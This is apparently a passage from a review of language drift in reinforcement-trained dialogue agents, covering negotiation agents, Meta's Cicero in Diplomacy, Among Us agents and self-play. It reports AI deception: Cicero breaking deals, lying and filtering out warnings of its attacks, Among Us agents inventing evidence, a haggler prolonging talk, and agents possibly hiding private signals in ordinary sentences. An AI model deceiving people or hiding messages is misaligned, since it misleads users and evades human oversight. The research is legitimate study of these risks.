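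Zhao and colleagues also tried codes made of continuous numbers instead of symbols. These did worse, and reward training on them was often unstable. They suspect that the chooser picked codes from regions that supervised training had never covered, where the generator's behaviour is undefined.

The same risk could arise with larger models. In *Dialogue Action Tokens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) froze a language model and trained a small planner to steer each message with a continuous vector. They report that this prevents reward training from degrading the model's language, and that a steered LLaMA model outperformed GPT-4 in simulated social situations. Freezing the model keeps its weights from changing, but the planner could still make the text less readable if its vectors stray too far from the model's usual inputs.

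### How much does freezing the generator matter?

*Dialog without Dialog Data* (Cogswell, Lu and colleagues, 2020) tested the parts of such a design separately. Its agent asks questions to find out which of several pictures its partner has in mind. The agent first learned from single questions that people had written about pairs of similar pictures. It then learned to hold a whole conversation with no human dialogues and only its final guesses to learn from. A planner picks a code of 128 symbols, each with four possible values, and a speaker turns the code into a question. The partner that answers the questions stays frozen.

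The speaker learned by a variational method, in which an encoder turns a human question q into a code z and the speaker has to reconstruct the question. Training maximises

E[ log p(q | z) ] − (1/N) × Σ KL( e(z_n | q, pictures) ‖ uniform )

where e is the encoder's distribution and N is the number of symbols. The second term charges the encoder for every symbol that departs from a random choice, so the code carries only what helps to reconstruct the question. It probably also gives the speaker practice on a wide range of codes, which makes later ones less likely to confuse it.

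The perplexity scores in the table come from a language model trained on human questions. Relevance is the answering program's estimate of whether a question applies to at least one of the pictures.

| Code | Speaker's first training | Speaker during the game | Correct guesses | Perplexity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | Variational | Fixed | 80% | 2.53 | 0.85 |
| Symbols | Variational | Learning | 82% | 2.54 | 0.85 |
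| Continuous | Variational | Fixed | 75% | 2.45 | 0.66 |
| Continuous | Plain imitation | Fixed | 78% | 4.27 | 0.83 |

Letting the speaker learn made almost no difference to these measures, although Cogswell and colleagues read its questions and found them somewhat harder to understand. The initial training method mattered more. With plain imitation, perplexity rose to 4.27 even though the speaker was fixed. Cogswell and colleagues conclude that fixing the speaker played only a minor role.

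That conclusion holds for a speaker with variational training, which already had little tendency to drift. Another agent in the paper used plain imitation and continuous codes, and its speaker kept learning. Its perplexity was between 10.6 and 40.7 in the six versions of the game reported, well above the fixed speaker's average of 4.27. The two figures cover different sets of games, but the gap suggests that freezing helps a good deal when the initial training was poor.

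The full design also did better with people. When Mechanical Turk workers answered its questions, the agent picked the right picture out of four 69% of the time, compared with 45% for the agent with none of the protections. The version with no practice at the game scored 23%, about the same as guessing.

Protecting the language lowered accuracy in one setting. With nine everyday photographs and nine questions, the protected agent guessed correctly 53% of the time, compared with 78% for the unprotected agent. With pictures of animals and birds, the protected agent did much better than the unprotected one.

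Most of the agent's progress came from making better use of the answers. Before practice, it guessed correctly 72% of the time on average. Practice raised this to 78% when it had to ask the same questions as before, and to 81% when the questions could change too. Its language may have stayed stable partly because it had little to gain in this game from asking anything new.

### Asking an expert about new moves

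A frozen partner can limit the search for new strategies even when the agents don't use natural language. Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, studied this in the item-splitting game with agents that exchange only five acts: propose, insist, agree, disagree and end. They call the learner Alice and her supervised partner Bob.

Bob has learned from a fixed set of dialogues. When Alice tries something that these dialogues don't contain, he has no sensible response, so her reward is a poor guide to whether the move was good. She ends up badgering him, much as the Facebook negotiators did their partner. Mixing in supervised updates keeps Alice close to the same dialogues, but if they contain few disagreements, she becomes too willing to compromise.

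Kwon and colleagues therefore update Bob as Alice learns.

1. Alice negotiates with Bob and learns from reward.
2. Each negotiation gets a novelty score, which is the lowest log-probability that Bob's model assigns to any of Alice's acts.
3. For the 500 most novel negotiations, an expert takes over Bob's side and plays to the end.
4. Bob trains again with these examples added, and Alice continues against the new Bob.

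If Alice badgers Bob, the expert can refuse, and Bob learns to refuse next time. If she finds a deal that suits both sides, Bob learns to accept it.

In one game, an agent trained on reward alone kept demanding almost everything and got nothing. An agent with supervised updates mixed in made a modest request and got 7 points to its partner's 6. Kwon and colleagues' Alice opened with a moderate proposal, raised her demand and got 9 points to her partner's 2. Alice got 2 more points than the agent that made the modest request, but her partner got 4 fewer than that agent's partner, so the two together earned 11 points instead of 13.

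On average, Alice gained a larger advantage over her partner than the agent with supervised updates did, and she reached Pareto-optimal deals more often than the agent trained on reward alone. Both results held with 101 human participants, although people outscored every agent on average. Participants considered Alice one of the fairest agents but found her strategy the least novel, even though it was the most novel by the log-probability measure. This may be because moves that are new to Bob can be ordinary to people.

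The expert in these experiments was another program trained on the full set of human dialogues, while the other agents started from a deliberately repetitive subset. Part of Alice's advantage may therefore come from indirect access to better data. When the starting data were more varied, picking negotiations at random worked better than picking the most novel ones. Kwon and colleagues hoped to use people as experts, and estimated that 50 of them could annotate 500 negotiations in about ten minutes.

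Separating strategy from wording makes this kind of updating safer. Bob can change without any risk to the agents' English, because the agents write no English in this experiment. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether the new strategies would still work once a generator put them into words.

### Strategies that need new sentences

The dialogue acts record little beyond the intent and the price, so they leave out much of what people do when they bargain. In the haggling data, buyers appealed to sympathy by mentioning a sick mother, and sellers praised the goods or offered free delivery. The generator might retrieve such a sentence, but the chooser can't specify one, so it can't learn from reward when offering free delivery is worthwhile.

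Learned codes are more flexible. In 1,000 dialogues, Yarats and Lewis's supervised agent sent 875 different messages, 60% of which did not appear in the training data. The new messages still expressed the kinds of move that people had made. A larger set of codes allows more moves but leaves more combinations that the generator was not trained on.

Even with the wording fixed, the chooser still needs to explore its options. Before reward training, Zhao and colleagues gently pushed it towards using all codes equally. Without this step, it began reward training with nearly all its probability on a few codes and ended with a score of 4.23 instead of 7.27.

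Some recent systems use a large language model as the generator. In *UP-NRPA* (2026), a planner picks from a predefined set of strategies, each with a written instruction for the language model. *PRISMA* (2026) describes an earlier planner, PPDPP, which is first trained by imitation and then learns from AI feedback in self-play. A language model can carry out an instruction in far more ways than a store of old sentences allows, but reward still trains only the choice among strategies that someone has listed.

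Other developers train the whole model. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) trains sellers against a frozen buyer, with a KL penalty of strength 0.04. The buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) went through greed, deadlock and concession before it developed persuasion tactics that ran over several turns. A model that only chooses from a list of acts could find such tactics only if the list already included them.

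A similar split between wording and strategy can appear even when nothing enforces it. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that its agents learned bargaining phrases through imitation and learned when to commit through reward. After reward training, phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" appeared in 13.3% of messages in the haggling game.

### Ordinary sentences with private uses

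A fixed generator controls which sentences an agent can write, but not what the agent uses them for. The act-based haggler rewarded for long conversations is a mild example. When it played the buyer, 42.4% of its messages were questions, compared with 30.2% for the other agents. A seller would assume the buyer wanted the answers, but the agent had learned to ask questions because they kept the conversation going.

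Two agents that learn together could also give ordinary sentences hidden meanings. Suppose one code usually produces "I need the hat" and another "I would like the hat". The sender could learn to use the first when it is willing to give up the balls and the second when it isn't, and the receiver could learn the difference. Both sentences would be good English, and a person would miss the signal. If the receiver could always tell from the wording which code was used, fifty codes could carry up to 5.6 bits of such information per message, and Zhao and colleagues' codes up to 43.

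None of these experiments looked for private signals, and most made them unlikely by also keeping the partner fixed. Evidence from other games suggests that private signals are a real danger when the partner learns. Human captions in the picture game and human orders in the strategy game of Jacob and colleagues both took on private meanings.

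## Cicero: human-imitating dialogue in Diplomacy

Cicero is a program that Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy, in which each player talks to six others. Much like the smaller negotiators, it separates strategy from wording. Its messages come from a language model that only imitates people. Reward training shapes its choice of moves, and a divergence penalty keeps those moves close to human play. Cicero scored about twice as much as the people it played, and hardly any of them suspected it was a machine. Researchers disagree about how honest its messages were.

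In Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres. The first to control 18 wins. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then reveal their orders at the same time. An order can move a unit or have it support another unit's move, even if that other unit belongs to a different player. Players need each other's support to make progress, but no promise is binding.

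Support counts only if it matches the supported move exactly. It may not matter which of two allies attacks and which supports, but if they expect different arrangements, the attack fails. A player therefore has to share the other players' habits. This is true even in "no-press" Diplomacy, where players can't send messages and can signal only through their moves, which can drift from human usage much as words can.

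### An agent that never saw a human game

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, starting from random networks. In a two-player version of the game, where players have nobody to cooperate with, DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players.

The results were different in the seven-player game. A player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of all players' squares, so seven equal players would average 14.3%. The table gives the score of one agent playing against six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier program built from human games.

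| One agent | Six opponents | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA played well against copies of itself but below average against human-like programs. Two DORA agents trained with the same method but different random numbers each played badly against six copies of the other, apparently because they had settled on different conventions.

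The agent in the last two rows began with networks trained on human games and then learned by self-play. It did best when the network that proposed its moves in training games was never updated and training was stopped early. That fixed network anchored the agent too, although the agent was not penalised for choosing the less human of the proposed moves.

### Planning close to human play

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) added such a penalty with a method called piKL, which works while the agent is playing and doesn't change any network's weights.

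1. A supervised model of human play proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player. An action is a full set of orders for that player's units.
2. The program estimates the value Q(a) of each action a, given what the other players have been choosing so far.
3. It assigns each action a probability π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp( Q(a) / λ ), where τ(a) is the supervised model's probability.
4. It repeats the last two steps and averages the results, because a change in one player's choices changes the value of everyone else's.

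The formula, given here as Cicero later used it, has the same form as the optimum under a divergence penalty, with λ as the penalty strength. At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human moves about as accurately as the supervised model did, and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that model. With a weaker penalty, λ = 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy in predicting human moves.

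The search without a penalty chose from the same human-like proposals but still predicted human orders less well. Rerankers in the picture game had a similar problem, because a frozen model supplied every sentence but the choice among them could still drift. DORA did worst on this test, predicting only 29.1% of human orders.

### Training close to human play

Self-play can improve an agent more than planning alone, but DORA's play diverged from human conventions during self-play. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) used piKL inside the self-play games and kept the same supervised model as the anchor throughout. Each simulated player drew its own penalty strength from a set, so some players stuck closely to human habits while others mostly pursued points.

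They trained two agents this way, Diplodocus-High with strengths of 0.1 and 0.01, and Diplodocus-Low with 0.1 and 0.0001. After the opening turn, both agents chose their own moves at a very weak strength, 0.0001, but still predicted that others would play more like people.

A comparison agent, BRBot, trained only against players that imitated people. This applied the Facebook negotiators' frozen-partner method to moves. These agents and DORA then played 50 games each. In every game, the other six players were people who knew that one player was a program but not which one. The ranks cover the 43 participants, human and machine, who played at least five games.

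| Agent | Score against people | Rank | Score among mixed programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 | 29% |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 | 18% |
| DORA | 13% | 32 | 13% |

The scores against people have a standard error of three or four percentage points, so they distinguish DORA from the rest but not BRBot from Diplodocus, which only the games among programs distinguish. Bakhtin and colleagues think an agent trained only against imitations learns to rely on blunders that real players seldom make, much as Facebook's negotiation agents relied on a partner that gave in.

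Starting self-play from a model trained on human games was not enough to keep an agent's play human-like. Without a penalty for departing from that model, the agent became steadily worse at predicting human moves. Diplodocus-High, which trained with the penalty, continued to predict them accurately and also became a stronger player.

The strongly and weakly regularised agents hardly differed in their scores. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. Each named a Diplodocus agent as the most human-like: two chose High and one chose Low. One expert found High "practical" and "boring" and greatly admired Low, but another considered Low very weak. The third saw Low make moves that people would not expect but that were stronger than a person's. This is some evidence that a weaker anchor left room for new strategies, although each expert saw only seven games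 per agent.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applied the same approach to Hanabi, a cooperative card game. It also kept one supervised model as the anchor throughout to keep the agent from drifting from human conventions.

### From planned moves to messages

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Science*, 2022) describes Cicero, which adds conversation to strategic play. It has a strategy engine that plans moves, a dialogue model that writes messages, and filters that discard bad messages.

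The strategy engine uses piKL, with a supervised model that takes both the conversation and the board as input. In one example, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England's fleet will withdraw, and it pulls back its own. If England replies with hostility, Cicero predicts an attack and keeps its armies on the coast. If England asks it to abandon two valuable positions, Cicero pulls back its fleet but keeps the positions, because giving them up would leave it too exposed.

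The engine learned how much each position is worth through reward training in self-play games. These games had no messages, since simulating conversations would have taken too much computing time. Human games showed how players who talk coordinate their moves, so a fixed anchor learned from those games was used in place of conversation. Because Cicero's copies exchanged no messages in training, they had no chance to develop a verbal code.

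The dialogue model has 2.7 billion parameters. It first learned from internet text, then learned to predict the next message in human Diplomacy games from the earlier messages, the board and an intent, which is a set of planned moves for the writer and the recipient.

Players don't label their messages with the moves they intend, and their actual moves are a poor substitute, because players lie and change their minds. The researchers therefore trained a separate model to infer the moves that a message implied. They trained it only on turns where a lie detector had classified the player as truthful, and had it predict the moves as if the conversation had ended in agreement at that point. Its labels matched the content of messages 97% of the time in a small test, compared with 77% for a simpler method. If a player wrote "I'll support you" and then attacked, the label would normally still be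 support, so the dialogue model learned to use those words when the plan was to support.

During a game, Cicero sets its own half of the intent to the moves it currently plans to make. For the recipient's half, it looks at moves that player might plausibly make and picks the one best for Cicero. The dialogue model then writes a message that fits both halves. Expert players rated unfiltered messages in 126 situations.

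| Information given to the dialogue model | Fits the board | Fits the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

The filters remove many of the remaining errors. Sixteen classifiers, trained to tell human messages from corrupted or machine-made ones, caught 83% of nonsensical messages in a test. Another filter caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan, and discarded 24% of all messages. A third filter estimates how the other players would respond to a message and blocks it if sending it would make Cicero's planned moves less valuable. This mainly stops Cicero from telling a victim about an attack.

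### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 games and sent 5,277 messages in an online league between August and October 2022. Each turn allowed five minutes of negotiation. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

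The opponents didn't know they were playing a program. None of their messages during the games showed any suspicion, and only one player raised the possibility, in a chat afterwards. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero sometimes contradicted its own plans or misread the board, and suspect that the fast pace helped it go undetected, since hurried people make similar mistakes.

Players who expected a machine were better at spotting Cicero. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games in which two to four people played and Cicero filled the other seats. They told the players beforehand that Cicero would be playing and asked them to guess which opponents were machines. The players' F-score, which combines the share of machines they found with the share of their accusations that were right, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the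 end. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can reliably identify Cicero.

The final figure is less impressive than it looks, because about two-thirds of each person's opponents were Cicero. If the F-score measures success at finding Cicero, someone who guessed that every opponent was Cicero would have scored about 0.8. But players who had met Cicero before did better than newcomers, which suggests that it behaved in recognisable ways.

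Nothing in either study suggests that Cicero's English became unreadable. The dialogue model was not trained on reward, so the usual cause of language drift was absent. A smaller risk of drift remained within each game, because the model imitates the style of its own earlier messages, and one short or incoherent message makes another more likely.

### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They base this claim on the intent, which ties what Cicero writes about the current turn to what it plans to do.

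Park and colleagues (2023) read the game records and disagreed in *AI Deception*. They accuse Cicero of premeditated deception, broken deals and outright lies. In their main example, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also retells, Cicero, playing France, promised to support England while arranging an attack with Germany. In another game it broke an agreement by attacking Russia. It also once implied to a player that it had a girlfriend.

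Cicero's design allows all of this. It recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, so a promise can match the plan when Cicero makes it and be false by the end of the turn. Its intents for later turns come from a model that imitates people, not from the planner, so a promise about next year needn't correspond to any plan. The filter for contradictions missed about a third of them. Intents also cover only moves, so in everything else the model imitates what people write, including remarks about a private life that can be true when a person makes them but false when a program does.

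These mechanisms can explain false statements without a planner that sets out to lie, so "premeditated" may be too strong. Examining the intents behind Cicero's messages could settle this, but the messages alone can't. The filter that hides attacks is harder to excuse because its purpose is to keep other players from learning information they could use against Cicero. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classifies Cicero as deceptive on similar grounds, judging a system by what it leads people to believe rather than by what its designers wanted. By that standard, a system can describe its moves honestly and still be deceptive.

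Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure the behaviour by translating messages into a formal notation for moves. They counted a broken commitment whenever a player agreed to a move and didn't make it, and a successful persuasion whenever a player adopted a suggested move that hadn't been in their original plan.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Messages that recipients marked as lies | Successful persuasion attempts |
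|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | 14.4% | 10.9% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | – | 8.6% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 7.1% | 21.1% |

People broke commitments at a higher rate than Cicero, which Wongkamjan and colleagues take as evidence that people are more deceptive. But Cicero's rate is lower partly because it writes more messages. The counts in the first two rows, which cover the same pairs of players, are 53 and 63. Only about half of the cases the detector flagged were real, so this difference is too small to rely on.

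The detector also misses most of what Park and colleagues complain about. It doesn't catch betrayed alliances, concealed plans or promises that develop over a long exchange, and it can't distinguish a lie from a change of plan. The two studies are therefore compatible, since Cicero could keep its word on individual moves about as often as people do and still mislead them in the ways the game records show.

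People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. These suspicions are poor evidence of actual lies, because people spotted only five of the 45 lies that they admitted telling one another. But the suspicions show that readable English was not enough for people to judge what Cicero would do.

### What the human data cost and what reward could not improve

Cicero needed data from 125,261 human games, 40,408 of which included conversation, for a total of almost 13 million messages. The Facebook negotiators had learned from 5,808 dialogues. Few tasks leave a record as large as Cicero's, and using one raises a privacy problem. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) warns that the messages may contain personal information, although the website used automated methods to remove what it could before sharing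 them.

Imitation and filtering also limited how good Cicero's wording could be. The dialogue model could not learn from reward whether one way of asking for support worked better than another. Cicero's suggestions to people succeeded about half as often as suggestions from other people. The cause may be the wording, the suggestions themselves or the players' distrust of a program they knew was present.

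Language may have contributed little to Cicero's victories. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero in which three copies could send messages and four could not. In some games the three wrote normally, in others only their messages about moves got through, and in the rest they sent random messages from old games. Compared with random messages, the best kind of communication gained them 0.2 supply centres, a difference that could easily be chance. A copy gained 2.8 from playing France instead of Russia. People may respond to messages more than copies of Cicero do, so this doesn't show that talking was useless in the league. But better tactics probably mattered more than persuasion when Cicero beat the forewarned players in 20 of 24 games.

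The strategy engine also considered only the current turn when choosing intents. It didn't estimate how a message would affect relationships with other players later in the game, and it couldn't choose to ask a question or explain a betrayal. Bakhtin and colleagues considered intents that would also specify a tone or another player's moves. They found that these were harder to label in human messages, harder for the planner to choose, and more likely to put the dialogue model in situations its training hadn't covered.

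## Language-model agents trained to talk in games

Cicero needed almost 13 million human messages, and reward was never used to improve how it worded requests. Sarkar, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025) mention both drawbacks in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, and instead use reward to train the whole model. They start with a pretrained language model, which can already write English without examples of the task.

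A language model has been trained on far more English than the 2017 negotiators were, but it may still need an anchor. Sarkar and colleagues found that their agents stopped using English when the anchor was too weak. Another group trained GPT-3.5 for ten rounds without an anchor. Its output stayed readable, but in one version of the game it began to use its proposals in a way that only its own copies could interpret.

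### Rewarding crewmates for changing minds

Among Us is a video game in which most players, the crewmates, carry out tasks while a hidden imposter tries to kill them. Sarkar and colleagues built a text version with a small grid of rooms and trained language-model agents on games with four crewmates and one imposter. When someone reports a body, each living player speaks twice, in at most 20 tokens each time, and then they all vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by ejecting the imposter or finishing their tasks. They lose once the imposter has killed all but one of them.

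The players are copies of RWKV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They learned without any human games.

A win or loss is weak evidence of which messages helped. Before the discussion and after each message, the program therefore prompts every living crewmate to say whom it would vote for, and records the probability that crewmate gives to the true imposter. The answers don't affect the game, but training uses them in two ways.

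- For listening, each crewmate makes a supervised update that raises this probability. The loss is −log π(q | h), where q is a vote for the true imposter and h is everything the crewmate has seen and heard.
- For speaking, the crewmate that wrote the message earns B_after − B_before, where B is the sum of these probabilities over all living crewmates.

Suppose three crewmates assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to the true imposter, for a total of 0.9. After a message, they assign 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, for a total of 1.3, so the speaker receives a reward of 0.4. Imposters learn from the same reward with its sign reversed.

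### Three anchors and the failures without them

Sarkar and colleagues adopted three safeguards after seeing discussions degenerate.

| Anchor | How it works | What happened when it was weak or missing |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, strength 0.05 | Deducts reward for diverging from the pretrained model | Agents wrote random tokens after a few iterations and stopped improving |
| Frozen crewmate | One crewmate is always a fixed model that has learned only to identify imposters | Crewmates stayed silent and voted out whoever spoke |
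| World-modelling loss | Agents keep learning to predict the game's next description of the scene | Agents put the codes for game moves into their messages |

The printed formula for the penalty has the wrong sign and would reward divergence, but the text makes clear that a penalty was intended.

The random tokens fit the view of Noukhovitch and colleagues that much drift results from noisy training. They don't look like a private code, since play did not improve when they appeared. Every model trained by reinforcement learning drifted this way when the penalty was too low, so pretraining alone did not keep these agents speaking English. Sarkar and colleagues say the penalty needed careful tuning, but they don't report the other strengths they tried.

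The silent crewmates' blank lines were a useful convention, because only the imposter spoke and everyone voted against it. In other runs, the crewmates waited in the starting room and voted out anyone who left. These tricks won nearly every game in the first round of training, but they would fail if the imposter had adapted to them or a crewmate had not learned them.

A divergence penalty does little to keep agents from going silent. Suppose the pretrained model stays silent in one turn out of a hundred. An agent that is always silent then loses 0.05 × log 100, or about 0.23 points, per turn, while the difference between winning and losing is 2 points. Freezing one crewmate solved the problem because that crewmate kept talking, so the others could no longer assume that anyone who spoke was the imposter.

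The world-modelling loss ties the agents to text that the game generates from templates, such as "You see Player Green leaving to room 2". Their messages came to resemble this text, which probably helped other agents understand them, but templated text is a narrower standard than human conversation.

These accounts of failure are qualitative. Every trained agent with a published win rate had the safeguards, so the win rates measure the effect of the listening and speaking signals, not of the anchors.

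The pretrained model and a version with seven billion parameters each won less than 20% of their games. Ordinary reinforcement learning did better, and the full method about doubled its win rate. Most of the improvement came from learning to listen, and the speaking reward added relatively little. Agents trained without the listening loss voted almost at random, even when they started from a model that could identify imposters. After further rounds against imposters that adapted to them, the crewmates trained with the full method won 51 to 56% of games.

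### Correct accusations, invented evidence

Before training, the agents' messages tended to ramble. After training, crewmates often accused the imposter by name and cited evidence, such as having seen that player leave the room where the body was, though they frequently made this evidence up.

The speaking reward encourages this. It rewards agents for moving the others towards the correct suspect, so an invented sighting earns as much as a real one if it is equally convincing. In one discussion where Orange was the imposter, the crewmates Red and Yellow both claimed to be Orange, and Yellow also said that Orange had killed Red, who was alive and taking part. The group still voted Orange out.

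Naming a player generally made the others more likely to vote against that player, regardless of the rest of the message. This is pragmatic drift if the agents learned to respond to the name and ignore the rest of the sentence. The KL penalty does little to prevent it, because the sentences are ordinary English. The frozen crewmate may not prevent it either, since it could also have learned to treat a name as an accusation.

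A simpler explanation is that a small model mixes up facts. Sarkar and colleagues leave open whether larger models would make fewer unsupported statements. They also didn't test the agents with human players, so nobody knows whether a human crewmate would have followed these discussions or voted correctly afterward.

### Deal or No Deal without an anchor

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained GPT-3.5 to play Facebook's item-splitting game. Their main experiments used no human negotiations, divergence penalty or frozen partner. Each round of training has three steps.

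1. Two copies of the current model play 500 games, guided only by written instructions.
2. The program keeps each player's record of a game if that player scored above the average for the round.
3. The model learns to imitate the records that were kept, and both players in the next round are copies of the result.

This method, called filtered behaviour cloning, has no explicit anchor, but it limits how fast a rare habit can spread. If the program keeps half the dialogues and the model learns to reproduce them exactly, no dialogue can become more than twice as likely in one round. The first round was more selective because only 6.8% of the original model's games ended in a deal, so a dialogue could become about 15 times as likely. Nine more rounds of doubling would bring the total to about 7,500 times. A codeword that the original model used in one game in a million would then still appear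 in fewer than one in a hundred. Real training is less exact, and the model can generalise from the dialogues it imitates, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

Liao and colleagues also varied the players' goals. If a player's items are worth X points and the partner's are worth Y, the player's reward is

R = X + λ × Y

The original game has λ = 0. With λ = 1 the players share a common score, and with λ = −1 each gains only what the other loses.

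Mechanical Turk workers played 1,175 games against the models and earned a bonus for every point. The table shows results before and after training. A perfect score is 10 in the original game and 19 in the cooperative one.

| Game | Partner | Score | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Copy of itself | 0.4 to 5.8 | 6.8% to 96.4% |
| Original | People | 0.8 to 4.9 | 13.3% to 76.5% |
| Cooperative | Copy of itself | 0.7 to 12.1 | 6.8% to 91.0% |
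| Cooperative | People | 4.6 to 11.6 | 32.7% to 64.0% |

The cooperative score with people peaked at 11.6 and began to fall before the tenth round.

These are large gains with human partners, but GPT-3.5 started out so badly that it mainly had to learn the rules. Before training, it invented items, contradicted its own offers and submitted invalid proposals. In the original game with people, scores rose over the rounds of training (a correlation of 0.29) because the model learned to complete deals rather than to bargain for better ones. The correlation disappeared when Liao and colleagues left out games without a deal.

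This made the experiment a mild test of drift. Most of the errors that the reward corrected would also have confused a human reader, so training for reward made the model easier to understand. GPT-4 checked the messages for false claims about item values, impossible proposals and broken agreements. The share of messages with such errors fell from 27% to 6% in the original game and from 24% to 4% in the cooperative one. Reward and readability are more likely to conflict later, when a model already plays competently and could improve its score further by using a code.

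The wording did change. In the original game, dialogues became shorter and used fewer different words. In the cooperative game, they grew much longer, often because the players listed exactly what every item was worth to them. Two copies of a model can exchange long messages without difficulty, but people sometimes didn't finish reading them, and deals fell through as a result.

Liao and colleagues also tried training the model on examples before self-play. A model first trained on 300 human games from the Facebook data scored 4.8 with people. Two rounds of self-play raised this to 5.7, and a third lowered it to 5.5. Another model was first trained on games that GPT-4 had played against itself. Its score with people rose from 4.2 to 5.8 over two rounds of self-play, then dropped to 3.6 in the third, although its score with a copy of itself hardly changed (5.8 to 5.6). These differences could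 be due to chance, but they suggest that a good score in self-play doesn't reliably show that a model will do well with people.

### Proposals that mean the opposite

In the strictly competitive version, the model learned to list its partner's share in the private proposal at the end of a game, when it should have listed its own. No measure of fluency would have detected this error in its language.

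Suppose two players agree that the first takes both books and the second takes the hat. Normally the first submits "2 books" and the second "1 hat". Under the inverted convention, the first submits "1 hat" and the second "2 books". The proposals still add up to the full set, so this still counts as an agreement. But if only one player follows the convention, both claim the same items and the deal fails.

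During training, copies of the model reached agreement more often, but their results against GPT-4 did not improve. In preliminary tests with people, about 95% of games ended without a deal.

Liao and colleagues blame the rarity of agreements in this version, since a few reached through inverted proposals could dominate the training examples. The resulting convention is close to what Lu and colleagues call functional drift. A KL penalty might not have prevented it, because mixing up the two players' shares is an easy mistake that the original model probably made fairly often. A frozen partner that submitted proposals correctly would have made the convention useless.

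Liao and colleagues see their other results as evidence against the belief that self-play needs human data to keep its language readable. They suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overfit to itself, that better language models may resist drift, or that a model trained on text from many people may behave like a varied group of partners. The experiments don't separate these explanations or include a version with a reference penalty for comparison.

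### A frozen listener and a cost for speaking

*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025) studied whether being understood could teach a model better grammar, as it may for children. The speaker reads a passage and summarises it, and a frozen listener answers a question about the passage from the summary alone. The reward is the overlap between the listener's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1.

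A speaker could succeed by copying the whole passage, so each message also has a cost. In one version, training maximises

(1 − λ) × overlap − λ × (length of summary / length of passage)

The other version replaces length with surprisal, which is −log p(message) under the listener's language model. This λ balances the penalty on the message against the listener's success, and is unrelated to the λ in the negotiation game. At λ = 0 there is no penalty, and at λ = 1 only the penalty matters.

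The surprisal version resembles the reward for probable English in the translation game, and it too favours short messages.

Stöpler and colleagues trained a model with about 60 million parameters three times at each of λ = 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. With no penalty on messages, the summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to more than 70%, with more copied text. Penalizing length produced telegraphic messages with fewer words like "the" and "of", and the listener's answers became worse than before training when λ was 0.5 or higher. Penalizing surprisal kept the grammar closer to the original model's, and the answers became worse than before training only when λ was 0.9 or higher.

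In a preliminary test, Stöpler and colleagues removed all the common function words from the original passages, and the listener's answers became only slightly worse. The listener therefore gave a speaker little reason to keep those words.

Training the speaker to be understood did not improve its grammar at any setting, as measured by an automatic grammar checker and by a test in which the model chooses between correct and incorrect sentences. The model had scored close to chance on the second test before this training, so that test could hardly have shown a decline.

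Fluent text could also be inaccurate. According to one passage, the flags from all the Moon landings were still standing except the one from Apollo 11. With the surprisal cost at λ = 0.5, a trained speaker wrote that the Apollo 11 flags *were* still standing. With the length cost at the same setting, another speaker reduced the passage to "(31 mi) above the Moon."

Pretraining made a clear difference. A speaker pretrained on only 70 million tokens soon wrote nonsense in all four runs, even though its listener was frozen and it kept training on ordinary text between games. The fully pretrained speaker didn't collapse, but it trained for only 240 steps. It may also have had a second anchor, a KL penalty, because Stöpler and colleagues left unlisted settings at the defaults of the TRL software library, whose version of their training algorithm normally includes one.

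The researchers left out the instruction "Summarize:", which had preceded passages in the pretrained model's training, to reduce the model's bias towards its existing way of summarising and give it more freedom to explore. The instruction had therefore also acted as a weak anchor. Without it, the reward was lower at first but quickly caught up.

### Negotiators in 2026

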